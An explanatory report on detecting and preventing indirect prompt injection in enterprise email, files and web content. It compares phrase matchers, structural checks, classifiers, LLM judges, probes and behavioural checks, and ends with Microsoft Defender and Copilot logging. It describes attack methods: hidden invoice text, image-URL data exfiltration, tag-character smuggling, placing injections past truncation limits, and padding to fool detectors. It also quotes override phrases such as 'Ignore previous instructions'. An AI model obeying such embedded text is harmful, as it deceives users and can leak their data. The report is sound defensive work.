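# Monitoring enterprise email, web traffic and messages for prompt injection: detection and prevention compared

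## What prompt injection is and why companies look for it

Prompt injection is text that causes an AI system to follow instructions its operator or user did not intend it to follow. These systems run on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies now connect these models to mailboxes, file stores and chat channels, where they summarise messages, answer questions and sometimes send mail or change records. Anyone who can get text into those places can try to steer the AI. In 2025 Microsoft, which sells the workplace assistant Copilot, said prompt injection was one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it.

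Security teams scan email, web content, files and internal messages for signs of injection. They also restrict what the AI can read and do, so that an undetected injection can do little harm.

### One stream of text

When an employee types a request to a workplace assistant, a program uses it to build the prompt, which is the input the language model receives. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents the employee has permission to open, adds relevant text to the request, and sends the combined prompt to the model. The prompt usually begins with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt.

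All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Role tags mark where the user's words end and a retrieved document begins, but the tags are themselves tokens in the same sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) traces indirect attacks to this arrangement, in which sources that deserve very different levels of trust pass through the same layers of the model with no hard boundary between instructions and data. Microsoft researchers Hines, Lopez and colleagues had described the problem in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) and proposed marking outside text so that a model could better tell it apart. This helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that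 falls short of a security boundary.

Prompt injection is related to an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls the two flaws similar because in both an attacker uses a channel meant for data to deliver instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database in a form it can never execute. Language models can't have the same barrier because they only predict the next token and don't separate instructions from data. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the same kind.

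Models can mistake tool output, meaning what an AI agent gets back from a tool such as a search engine or a database, for a user's request if it is written like one. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of several models. They used identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so that the classifiers could learn only how the tags affected that activity. When they then tested text that sounded like a user's request but was tagged as tool output, it still registered mostly as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

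Many injections still fail, and how many depends heavily on the model. In an independent tracker of AI safety risks launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 tries compromised Google's two best models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and the weakest model, from Nvidia, 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios in browser tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), saw that model's results as progress in blocking specific cases but maintained that prevention in the general case is impossible. Attackers can also improve their odds by trying again, which costs almost nothing by email. In the figures Schneier quoted,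 a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and 15 attempts raised the figure to 20.0%.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the AI. For example, a customer might type a message that tricks a support chatbot into revealing its configuration. In indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft also calls cross-prompt injection (XPIA), the attacker places text in content that the AI reads for somebody else, and may never use the AI themselves. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's screening tool to approve the application. Indirect injection concerns a company scanning its mail and files because the victim is an employee who has made an ordinary request.

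Attackers can hide a prompt injection from human readers, but they don't have to. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, notes that the text can be invisible to people as long as the model parses it. Microsoft says a plain text file with nothing concealed in it can also carry an injection.

### An invoice with a hidden line

In an invented example, an outsider sends a firm's accounts department an email that looks like a routine supplier's invoice for 4,200 euros, due in thirty days. Between two paragraphs, in white text of size zero, the sender asks any AI that summarises the message to put an "urgent payment" line at the top. A clerk who opened the email would see only an ordinary invoice.

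Before opening the email, she asks her AI assistant what came in overnight. The assistant's software fetches the underlying code of the new messages, including the invisible sentence, and adds it to her request. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, her summary opens with a false demand for payment today. The demand reaches her through a tool she trusts, without anyone breaking into the firm's systems.

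Security companies have described cases close to this one. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on research by the email security firm Barracuda. One of Barracuda's examples is an invoice email with a hidden block of instructions for the summarising AI to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) covers researchers who made Copilot's email summaries carry phishing-style alerts.

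Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built a simple summariser that merged an email's headers and body into one prompt, fixed the criteria for success, and then ran a clean email and an injected one through it ten times each. The two emails looked virtually identical on screen, but 472 of the 1,009 characters that reached the model in the injected version were invisible injection text. All ten summaries of that version gave the attacker's invoice amount, which was more than five times the real one, and none mentioned the contradiction. Gibney used one message and one model, and left out every recommended safeguard. He also set the model's randomness to zero, so the ten runs are closer to one repeated result than to ten separate successes. The test shows that an unguarded summariser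 can fail completely and silently, but it did not measure how often a guarded one does.

A false line in a summary causes harm only if a person acts on it, but Microsoft lists more serious outcomes for assistants with more access. An injection can make the model gather private data and place it in the web address of an image. The user's browser then requests the image from the attacker's server, which delivers the data without a click. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, allowed this kind of attack. An assistant that can send mail may also send phishing links to the user's colleagues, and those messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account.

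### Where the text comes in

Prompt injections can enter through anything an assistant reads. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, records from business applications, the public web and whatever the user attaches. For agents, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) adds small fields in tool outputs that an outsider may be able to fill in, such as a calendar event's description, a review on a booking site or a single table cell.

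| Channel | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Inbound email | Anyone who has the address |
| Shared mailboxes | Anyone outside, where the mailbox accepts external mail |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment, review or answer there |
| Shared files | Colleagues, outside partners with editing rights, and the author of any document that someone saves |
| Chat messages | Colleagues, invited guests, and anyone who has taken over an employee's account |
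| Tool outputs | Whoever can write to the record behind them, such as a customer, a seller or a meeting organiser |

Shared mailboxes are an easy route for prompt injection to overlook. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that Copilot can read any shared mailbox to which the signed-in user has delegated access, so one message to an invoices address can enter the prompts of everyone who works from that mailbox. Fewer strangers can write to files and chats, but an attacker's text can still reach them as an internal message if an assistant forwards it. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia discusses injections that are stored in an assistant's long-term memory. He saw the greatest danger in assistants that have memory and can act, particularly if they take in content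 from outside the organisation or from sources that many people can modify.

### Detection, prevention and response

Detection means noticing signs of injection, called injection indicators, in content or behaviour. An indicator might be a phrase telling the AI to disregard its instructions, text invisible to human readers, or an action by the AI that the user's request does not explain. A detector is software that scores content or behaviour for these indicators and flags anything above a threshold. In the invoice example, a detector could score the email's full text when it arrives, or compare the summary with the visible message after the model has answered.

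*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between checking whether an injection is present and checking whether an attack succeeded. If the model ignores the hidden sentence in an email and summarises the invoice correctly, the email still contains an injection, and a detector is right to flag it even though no harm followed.

Prevention covers measures that stop an injection from reaching the AI or from causing harm, whether or not anyone recognises it as an attack. The firm could pass the model only the email text visible on screen, which is Gibney's first recommendation. It could also require a second person to approve every payment and every change of bank details. The false line may well still appear in the summary, but the money would not be sent. Microsoft classifies measures that stop harm separately, as impact mitigation.

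Response is what people and systems do once a detector has raised an alert. The security operations team, which investigates these alerts, would remove the invoice from the clerk's mailbox, look for the same message in other mailboxes, check whether any assistant had already summarised it, and warn the clerk before she pays. The team can't start this work until a detector raises an alert or an employee becomes suspicious.

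### Counting a detector's errors

A detector's detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of real injections that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The base rate, which depends on the traffic rather than the detector, is the share of scanned items that contain an injection. The example below uses invented counts for a detector that scans 10,000 emails.

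| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an injection | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%, and the base rate is 100 out of 10,000, also 1%. The first two rates have different denominators, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, as it does in this table (99 versus 90). The table uses a 1% base rate to keep the arithmetic simple; Liu assumes that, for agents, harmless tool outputs far outnumber injected ones. Raising the threshold makes a detector flag fewer harmless items but miss more injections.

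### Which controls have to recognise the attack

A company can run a detector in audit mode, where it records and alerts but lets the action continue, or in block mode, where it stops the action and so also serves as prevention. Liu describes the usual arrangement for agents, in which the detector screens each tool output before the agent sees it, and the system drops a flagged output or halts the task and asks a human. A false alarm then keeps the user's task from being completed.

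It is therefore more useful to distinguish controls that must recognise an attack to work from controls that don't need to. Office 365 IT Pros describes one of each. Microsoft's email gateway quarantines messages that it identifies as containing prompt injections, so it protects the clerk only if it identifies this one. A separate rule can keep all external email out of Copilot's answers. That rule stops the hidden sentence however the attacker words it, but the clerk also loses summaries of emails from genuine suppliers.

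Both detection and prevention can target hidden text in a message. A detector treats the text as evidence and has to determine whether it is malicious. A filter can strip all invisible text without making that distinction, but it does nothing about an injection written in visible text.

Training a model to resist injections does not fit neatly into either detection or prevention. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that ignores a command because it identifies the text as outside data from one that refuses because the command resembles attacks in its training. The second model recognises attacks, much as a detector does, and is likely to fail on unfamiliar ones. They interpret the evidence as showing that current defences rely mostly on recognising attacks.

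Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a given attack cannot succeed, to probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. It regards deterministic detection of indirect injection as an unsolved research problem. David C likewise gives priority to safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He distrusts filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. But he advises companies to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may reveal them early. A rule that silently keeps outside email away from the assistant would protect the clerk from the false invoice, but it would not alert the firm that someone had sent it.

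## How detectors recognise an injection

Detectors differ in what they examine. Phrase matchers, small classifiers and LLM judges examine the text of a message. Structural checks compare that text with what a person would see on screen. Probes read a model's internal activity as it processes the text. Behavioural checks compare what the AI is about to do with what the user asked for.

Several techniques are likely to miss the hidden sentence in the supplier's invoice because it only asks for an "urgent payment" line in the summary. It does not tell the AI to ignore its instructions, send an email or open a file.

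### Phrase matching

A phrase matcher searches text for wordings that occur in known attacks, and most of the work is compiling the list of phrases. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, started with phrases from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations. They identified recurring structures, such as overriding instructions, changing the AI's role and extracting its context, and collected alternative wordings for each part. They then made new phrases by replacing "ignore" with "forget", for example, or "instructions" with "commands", and had 3,963 phrases after removing duplicates.

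The Aho-Corasick algorithm searches a page for all 3,963 of these phrases in one pass, instead of making a separate pass for each. It first merges the phrases into a tree, in which phrases with the same opening share a branch, and then follows the branches as it reads the text character by character. When the next character does not fit, it jumps to the longest partial match still possible instead of starting again. The search time grows with the length of the text and hardly at all with the number of phrases. Khodayari and colleagues chose this method for a scan of more than a billion web pages because trained models would have been too expensive.

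The simplest output is match or no match. A matcher described in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, looks for six families of patterns, combines the matches into a score, and uses the score to decide whether to allow, review or block the prompt before the model reads it. Matching takes very little computation. In *CAITLYN* (2026), matching an item against stored attack signatures took about 0.01 seconds.

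Phrase matchers cannot tell an attack from an article about attacks. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only about half of their matches as injections; the others included tutorials, documentation and news stories. Matchers also miss paraphrases and attacks in languages that their phrase lists do not cover. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested regular expressions, patterns that each cover several wordings. They caught about 92% of attacks with explicit override language but only 35–45% of subtle attacks without it. The invoice is also a subtle attack, and a phrase matcher would let it through.

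### Structural checks

Structural checks look for text that reaches the model but not the human reader. Among the ways attackers hide such text, *CrackedPDFs* (2026) lists HTML comments, which stay in a page's code but don't appear in the browser, and doctored fonts, which draw one character on screen while the file stores another. Zero-width characters take up no space on screen and can split a word so that a phrase matcher misses it, but software can search for them by their code numbers. Software can also decode Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and pass the result to another detector.

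One way to find hidden text is to measure its formatting. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built such a detector for the recruitment company hireEZ. It flags a piece of text in a CV if any of the following holds:

- The font is smaller than about 4 points.
- The text colour is within 15 units of the background colour, on a scale where black and white are about 441 units apart.
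- The area of the page around the text shows almost no variation in brightness.
- Visible ink covers less than 1.5% of that area.

Hidden text can be harmless, like the invisible line in many marketing emails that mail programs show as a preview. The hireEZ detector therefore sends each flagged excerpt to a language model, which classifies it as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident.

The other way is to compare the stored text with the displayed page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that first looks for passages resembling a short list of suspicious phrases. It then makes an image of the smallest part of the page that holds the passage, runs optical character recognition (OCR) on it, and lists the words that are in the file but not in the image. If the suspicious words are among them, the tool reports a hidden prompt. This works however the attacker hid the text,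 but it is slow, taking an average of 68 seconds per academic paper on a 2021 laptop.

Murray searches for suspicious wording first because OCR is the most computationally demanding step, whereas Zhang and colleagues search for hidden text first and then consider its meaning. A search that starts with suspicious phrases could easily miss many of the injected CVs that Zhang and colleagues identified, because in more than 90% of them the hidden text contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills.

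Formatting rules are much faster than OCR. *ResumeShield* (2026), a defence for CV screening, took less than half a millisecond per short document. It detected every concealed injection in its benchmark but only half of those in plain visible text. Two of the hireEZ rules would flag the invoice's hidden sentence because it is white and has a font size of zero, but none would flag the same sentence in a readable footer.

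### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which is typical, learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text instead of following a fixed list. The larger of Prompt Guard 2's two versions takes in up to 512 tokens at a time, less than a page of dense text, according to its documentation, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*. Software splits longer documents into segments and scans them in parallel. Each segment receives a score between 0 and 1. In the examples in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a request that opens with "Ignore your previous instructions" scores 1.000. The usual rule is to flag a document if any segment scores above a threshold, often 0.5.

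On a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version takes 92.4 milliseconds to score a segment and the smaller one takes 19.3. Many other detectors that Liu tested do not split long documents into segments but cut the text off at a limit of between 512 and 2,048 tokens. An attacker can get past such a detector by placing the injection after that limit.

Prompt Guard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful or likely to work. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *LlamaFirewall* that the first version also tried to recognise text that redirects an AI without openly overriding its instructions. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about the user's goal or the application's purpose.

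Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, examined what such classifiers respond to. They wrote 504 sentences that an attacker might slip into a legal contract, varying one feature at a time. Putting "Ignore all previous instructions" in front of an otherwise unchanged sentence raised the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's average score by 0.90. Addressing a sentence to an AI system, which ought to be a warning sign, lowered the score it received from seven of the eleven classifiers.

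Heimann and colleagues also found that surrounding text can make a short injection harder to detect. They tested the same sentences alone and inside contracts. One older classifier, ProtectAI v1, recognised three of four override-style sentences on their own but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained them. This is less of a problem for the invoice email, which is short. Prompt Guard 2 would still probably miss the injection, because the hidden sentence adds a request without overriding an existing one.

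### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives a piece of content and a question about it. In the contract study, the question was a two-part test of an instruction's target and effect. The judge works from the meaning of the text, so it does not depend on particular phrases.

If the judge receives only the content, it has to guess what counts as unwanted. "Send the signed copy to our lawyers" might be an ordinary request between colleagues or an attempt to steal a document. Liu therefore gave the judge the user's request along with one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The answer had to be Yes or No. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, so Liu could turn the answer into a score:

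score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.6 and No a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. A security team can set a threshold on this score, as it would for any other detector.

Judges are slower than classifiers. In *CAITLYN*'s tests, a basic judge took 3.7 to 5.0 seconds per item, while a small classifier took 0.05 to 0.07 seconds. The judge cost less than a tenth of a cent per item, which adds up for a company that scans millions of messages. The judge also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can write instructions aimed at the judge.

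The question a judge is asked largely determines which injections it misses. A judge asked whether the invoice contains text written for an AI would probably answer yes. Liu's question is less certain to work, because the clerk did ask for a summary and the hidden sentence only changes what the summary contains. One of Liu's two judges caught 1% of the injections that altered how the assistant carried out the user's own task. Liu used only one wording, so a better one might catch more.

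### Probes inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for agents that have just received a tool output. Their probe takes the activations h₁ to hₙ from one layer, at the last token before the agent begins its reply, and computes

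score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. This adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Kale and Vishwanath say that Anthropic runs probes for prompt injection on tool outputs across many of its products. A company that rents an assistant from a supplier usually can't run probes itself because it has no access to the activations.

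A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may not be the injection. Researchers had often trained probes only on attacked conversations, using the moment just after the injection as the positive example and the other moments as negatives. As a result, the positives tended to come at particular points in the conversation and after longer tool outputs than the negatives did. Kale and Vishwanath built a simple classifier from seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the model. It scored almost as well as the probes on the standard test.

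Kale and Vishwanath fixed much of the problem by adding training examples of the same moment in a conversation without the attack, and of harmless notices in the attack's formatting. False alarms fell sharply, but detection in applications outside the training data still varied from model to model. They did not test attackers who know about the probe, and they cite other research in which such attackers wrote inputs that made the activations look harmless.

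Attention is another internal signal that detectors can use. In each of its many attention heads, a language model calculates how strongly each token draws on every other token. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the tokens of a tool output attend to the tokens of the user's request. It averaged this measure over all pairs of tokens, separately for each head in every layer, and gave the averages to a classifier. Injected instructions that conflicted with the request showed weaker attention to it.

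The AlignSentinel classifier labels text as containing a conflicting instruction, an instruction that fits the task, or no instruction. Jia and colleagues give the example of a grammar tool that tells a writing assistant to "use active voice for clarity". A detector that treats every instruction as an attack would block this advice, even though the user wanted it.

In the invoice example, a probe would read the assistant's activations after the assistant has read the email and before it writes the summary. The probe could flag the hidden sentence if it was trained on similar requests. But a genuine supplier might write "please treat this invoice as urgent", and Kale and Vishwanath's improved probes still raise some false alarms on harmless instructions like this that are addressed to people.

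### Behavioural checks

A behavioural check detects an injection by what the AI does next rather than by how the injection is worded. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, uses a large language model to review the agent's record so far, including its reasoning and tool calls, and check whether the agent is still working towards the user's goal. If the check fails, the system stops the agent.

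Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of a travel-planning agent that reads a review site. A hidden comment on the site contains instructions to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address. Prompt Guard scans the page first and removes the page if it recognises the attack. If it does not, the agent may begin to summarise the chat. AlignmentCheck can then stop the agent before it contacts the outside server, because summarising a private conversation has nothing to do with planning a trip.

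This needs a capable model that checks the record repeatedly while the agent works, which makes it one of the slowest methods. It also works only when an action looks out of place. In the invoice example, the clerk asked for a summary and the assistant wrote one, so comparing its actions with her request would find nothing wrong. To catch the false line, a check would also have to compare the content of the summary with the visible email.

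### Predicting the stages of an attack by email

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) combines text analysis with a check against the user's request. It treats an attack on an email assistant as a sequence of steps that can fail at any point. The assistant must retrieve the email, the text must get past existing defences, and the assistant must call a tool, such as one that sends mail. That call must contain the attacker's chosen address and content.

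The method was trained on data from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants attacked an email assistant. The challenge recorded how far each of more than 460,000 submissions got. About 47% passed the defences but triggered no tool call, and only 0.72% succeeded completely. A binary label of "attack" or "harmless" does not capture these differences.

For each new email, the detector works as follows:

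1. A text classifier scores the email's words and character sequences, giving more weight to those that are rare elsewhere.
2. Separate classifiers, called stage verifiers, estimate whether the email would get past defences, trigger a tool call, and produce the attacker's destination and content.
3. Fixed rules look for override phrases, language about using tools, and attempts to disguise text.
4. Consistency checks compare the email with the user's request. They look, for instance, for an instruction to send mail that the user did not ask for, or for a new recipient.
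5. A final formula, a logistic regression, combines these signals into one risk score.

A verifier for complete success was unreliable because so few submissions succeeded completely, and one version of the detector leaves it out. A lower threshold on the score can be used to select emails for people to review. A stricter threshold, set using harmless texts that contain suspicious words, can determine when to block an action or ask the user to confirm it. Everything runs on a company's own computers without calling a language model.

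The consistency checks make the detector less dependent on exact wording. When Hashmi and colleagues changed the target address, a keyword and the tool's name in the attacks, detection hardly fell, while a version that used only text and rules lost about a third of its detections. However, the detector misses attacks that resemble ordinary meeting confirmations, and an attacker who knows the model can lower the score by repeating words such as "please", "design" and "minutes". Hashmi and colleagues have not yet tried it in a live email agent.

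The invoice would probably get a low score here too, since it contains no new recipient or tool request. If the hidden sentence instead told the assistant to forward the supplier's bank details to an outside address, the consistency checks could detect a mismatch, because the clerk asked only for a summary.

### The techniques compared

The times below come from different computers and documents, so only large differences are meaningful.

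| Technique | What it sees | Speed | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | The text | About 0.01 seconds | Negligible | Message text |
| Structural checks | The text and how it appears on screen | Under 0.001 seconds for simple rules; a minute or so with OCR | Negligible for rules, higher for OCR | The original file or HTML |
| Small classifier | Segments of text | 0.02 to 0.09 seconds per segment | Hosting a small model | Message text |
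| LLM judge | The text, and sometimes the user's request | About 4 to 5 seconds | Just under a tenth of a cent per item | Message text, a language model and ideally the request |
| Probe | The model's activations | Almost no extra time | Training, then very little | The inside of the model |
| Behavioural check | The request and the AI's actions | Seconds, repeated during a task | Repeated calls to a large model | The agent's records and a way to stop it |
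| Email attack-stage method | The request, the email and signs of a planned action | No language model call | Low, on local computers | Emails and user requests |

The data a detector can access often determines which checks it can run, before speed becomes a consideration. A structural check cannot work on text that another program has already extracted from an email, because extraction removes the colours and font sizes. An email gateway processes a message before anyone has asked the assistant about it, so it has no request to compare the message with.

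### Why cheap checks run first

An LLM judge on every message would be slow and expensive, so many systems use a cascade. A cheap detector screens everything, and a costlier one examines only what it flags. If the cheap check takes t₁ seconds, the costly one takes t₂, and the cheap check passes on a share f of the traffic, the average time per item is

t₁ + f × t₂

Suppose a classifier takes 0.06 seconds per message, a judge takes 4 seconds, and the judge checks only the 5% of messages that the classifier flags. The average time per message is 0.06 + 0.05 × 4, or 0.26 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the judge alone.

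The saving depends on f, the fraction of inputs sent to the second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that the probe trained in the usual way, at its default threshold, would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, while the retrained probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, these would take about 88 hours and 21 hours respectively. *Exstill* (2026) describes a cascade at Google in which a probe passed about 8% of traffic to a larger model, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using the larger model for everything.

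A second check can also correct the first one's mistakes. Heimann and colleagues had Anthropic's mid-range model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screen every contract and sent only the ones it flagged to the more capable Opus 4.8. Haiku often flagged harmless instructions addressed to an AI. Opus cleared them without rejecting any correct detection, and the combination cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus on every contract.

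The second detector uses more compute than the first and checks only what the first flags, so it cannot recover an injection the first misses. If the first detector flags 90% of injections and the second confirms 95% of those, together they catch 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Teams can limit this loss by setting the first detector's threshold low. Each extra false alarm then requires a second check, which is less disruptive than blocking a legitimate email.

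LlamaFirewall avoids the problem by running AlignmentCheck whether or not Prompt Guard has flagged anything. This takes more compute, but an attack that passes the text filter still has to pass a check on behaviour. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) proposes choosing a detector for each input before any of them runs, instead of using the fixed order of a cascade.

For the invoice, the outcome depends on which check runs first. A phrase matcher would let the email through without sending it to the judge. A structural check would find the invisible sentence and send the judge only that, rather than a whole email about a routine payment.

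## What deployed systems monitor and record

Vendors' technical documentation is the main evidence of which detectors companies can deploy. It describes where a product scans, what it does with suspicious items and what it records. It rarely gives detection or false-positive rates, so it usually cannot show how well the product works.

Microsoft documents checks at four points: the mail gateway, the Copilot assistant, the employee's computer and the network connection to outside AI services. The mail gateway would check the supplier's invoice with the hidden "urgent payment" line before it reached the clerk's mailbox, and Copilot would check it when she asked for a summary. The checks on her computer and the network connection would apply only if she used a different AI tool.

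### At the mail gateway

In July 2026, Microsoft added a prompt injection check to Defender for Office 365, its email filtering service, as a public preview (Microsoft, 2026). The service already checked for phishing and other threats. The new check runs by default for organisations with the service's Plan 2 licence or the Microsoft 365 E5 bundle. On 2 September, Microsoft postponed the general release from early September to early October (Microsoft, 2026).

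When the filter identifies an injection, it gives the email the verdict "high confidence phish" and quarantines it before any assistant can read it. Because the verdict already existed, companies can keep their current policies and procedures. A separate label, "Prompt Injection Protection", shows analysts which technology made the detection.

According to O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026), Defender's filter reads an email's subject, its body with the HTML and styling, invisible or off-screen text, and quoted or forwarded messages. It decodes disguised passages, then combines a language model's classification with other email security signals. O365Reports says attackers also hide instructions in attachments, but does not list attachments among the content Defender examines.

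The filter would therefore scan the hidden sentence in the invoice, but might not flag it. Microsoft says the filter targets attacks that try to extract information, discover an assistant's tools or expose its system prompt, and the "urgent payment" line does none of these. O365Reports also uses an invoice as its example, but its hidden text opens with "Ignore previous instructions", the kind of phrase that even simple detectors catch.

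By default, the system deletes a quarantined message after 15 days. Only staff with at least the Security Administrator or Compliance Administrator role can review messages with this verdict, so a false positive could lead to a genuine invoice being deleted before anyone in accounts knew it had arrived. Microsoft asks customers to report false positives and lets them add exceptions to an allow list.

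Looking for injections on the quarantine page is slow, because a reviewer has to open each phishing message to see which technology caught it. O365Reports recommends Threat Explorer, which can filter by the injection label. Analysts can also query a table of email events for the sender, recipient, subject and delivery action of every message with that label. They could use the results to spot repeated attempts to target the accounts department, for example.

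Licensing also affects coverage. Office 365 IT Pros argues that any shared mailbox that receives outside email should have Plan 2, and provides a script that searches 90 days of message records for mailboxes that need it. Organisations without Plan 2 can still use the separate rule that keeps external email out of Copilot.

### A search for injections that found phishing

While developing the email protection, Microsoft (2026) wrote a hunting rule, which searches email data for leads that analysts can investigate. The rule looked for ASCII smuggling, which hides text in Unicode "tag" characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of 128 tag characters. Many of them correspond to ordinary letters and punctuation, but most programs do not display them. An attacker can use them to write a whole instruction that a person will not see but a language model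 may read.

The first version of the rule flagged any message that contained a tag character. This included harmless emails with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which Unicode builds from tag characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining hits were also harmless. They came from email security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers who were forwarding or testing such messages.

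On 8 February 2026 the rule matched about 21,000 messages. It matched more than 1.3 million the next day and 2.37 million on the busiest day. Analysts read a sample and found no instructions to an AI. The senders were running a phishing campaign about business loans and had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters searching for those words would miss them. About 96% of the volume came from finance-themed domains belonging to the campaign.

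The rule correctly detected the tag characters, but anyone who counted its hits as prompt injections would have reported a huge wave of attacks on AI assistants that never happened. The rule also added little protection against this campaign, because other checks, such as sender reputation, had flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on them.

Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters before keyword filtering and again before the text reaches an AI system. The second step is a preventive control because it removes instructions written in tag characters without having to recognise them.

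### Inside the assistant

If the gateway delivers the invoice, Copilot's own classifiers may still detect the hidden sentence when the clerk asks Copilot what came in overnight. Microsoft says Copilot blocks user prompts it identifies as malicious and ignores injected instructions it detects in retrieved content. Security teams previously could not see these attempts.

Two fields in Copilot's audit log now record what the classifiers found. JailbreakDetected is true if a user's prompt appears to be an attempt to get around Copilot's safeguards. XPIADetected applies separately to each item Copilot opened, so analysts can see which email or file caused a detection.

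Microsoft's documentation describes the rest of the record. The table shows what it could contain for the clerk's request, with invented details.

| Part of the record | Content for the clerk's request |
|---|---|
| User, time and place | The clerk's account, 8:40 a.m., Outlook |
| Messages | Identifiers of her prompt and Copilot's answer; JailbreakDetected is false |
| Accessed resources | An identifier for each email Copilot read; XPIADetected is true for the invoice if a classifier recognised the injection |
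| Details of each resource | Its type, any sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read, created or changed it |

Organisations with auditing switched on get these records without further setup. They must pay per record for AI applications from other suppliers, and Microsoft keeps those records for 180 days.

The record is useful even if the classifiers miss the injection. XPIADetected would be false, but the log would still list the invoice among the items Copilot had read. If the clerk later phoned the supplier and learned that the urgent demand was fake, the security team could search the log for other employees whose assistants had opened the same message and who might have seen a false summary.

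These records may not fully cover email. The audit documentation defines XPIADetected for any resource and gives email identifiers as an example of what a record can hold, but Microsoft's announcement of the Defender integration describes the field only for injections in files on SharePoint, its file-sharing service.

Security teams can query the Copilot records in Defender's CloudAppEvents table. The built-in alerts cover only injection attempts from a user, network address or session that Defender already considers risky. They suit direct injection by a user who makes many attempts, but are less suited to the invoice attack, because the clerk is the victim and her account and computer may look normal. An analyst might have to search for XPIADetected to learn of the attack at all.

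Google's Gemini shows the user more of this information. Google says Gemini checks emails and files before summarising them and leaves out any that contain a threat. The user sees a notice that Gemini excluded some content for security reasons, or that it blocked a security risk. With Gemini, the clerk might get a summary of her other messages and a warning that something was missing. She could then open the email herself, which would be sensible if it was a genuine invoice.

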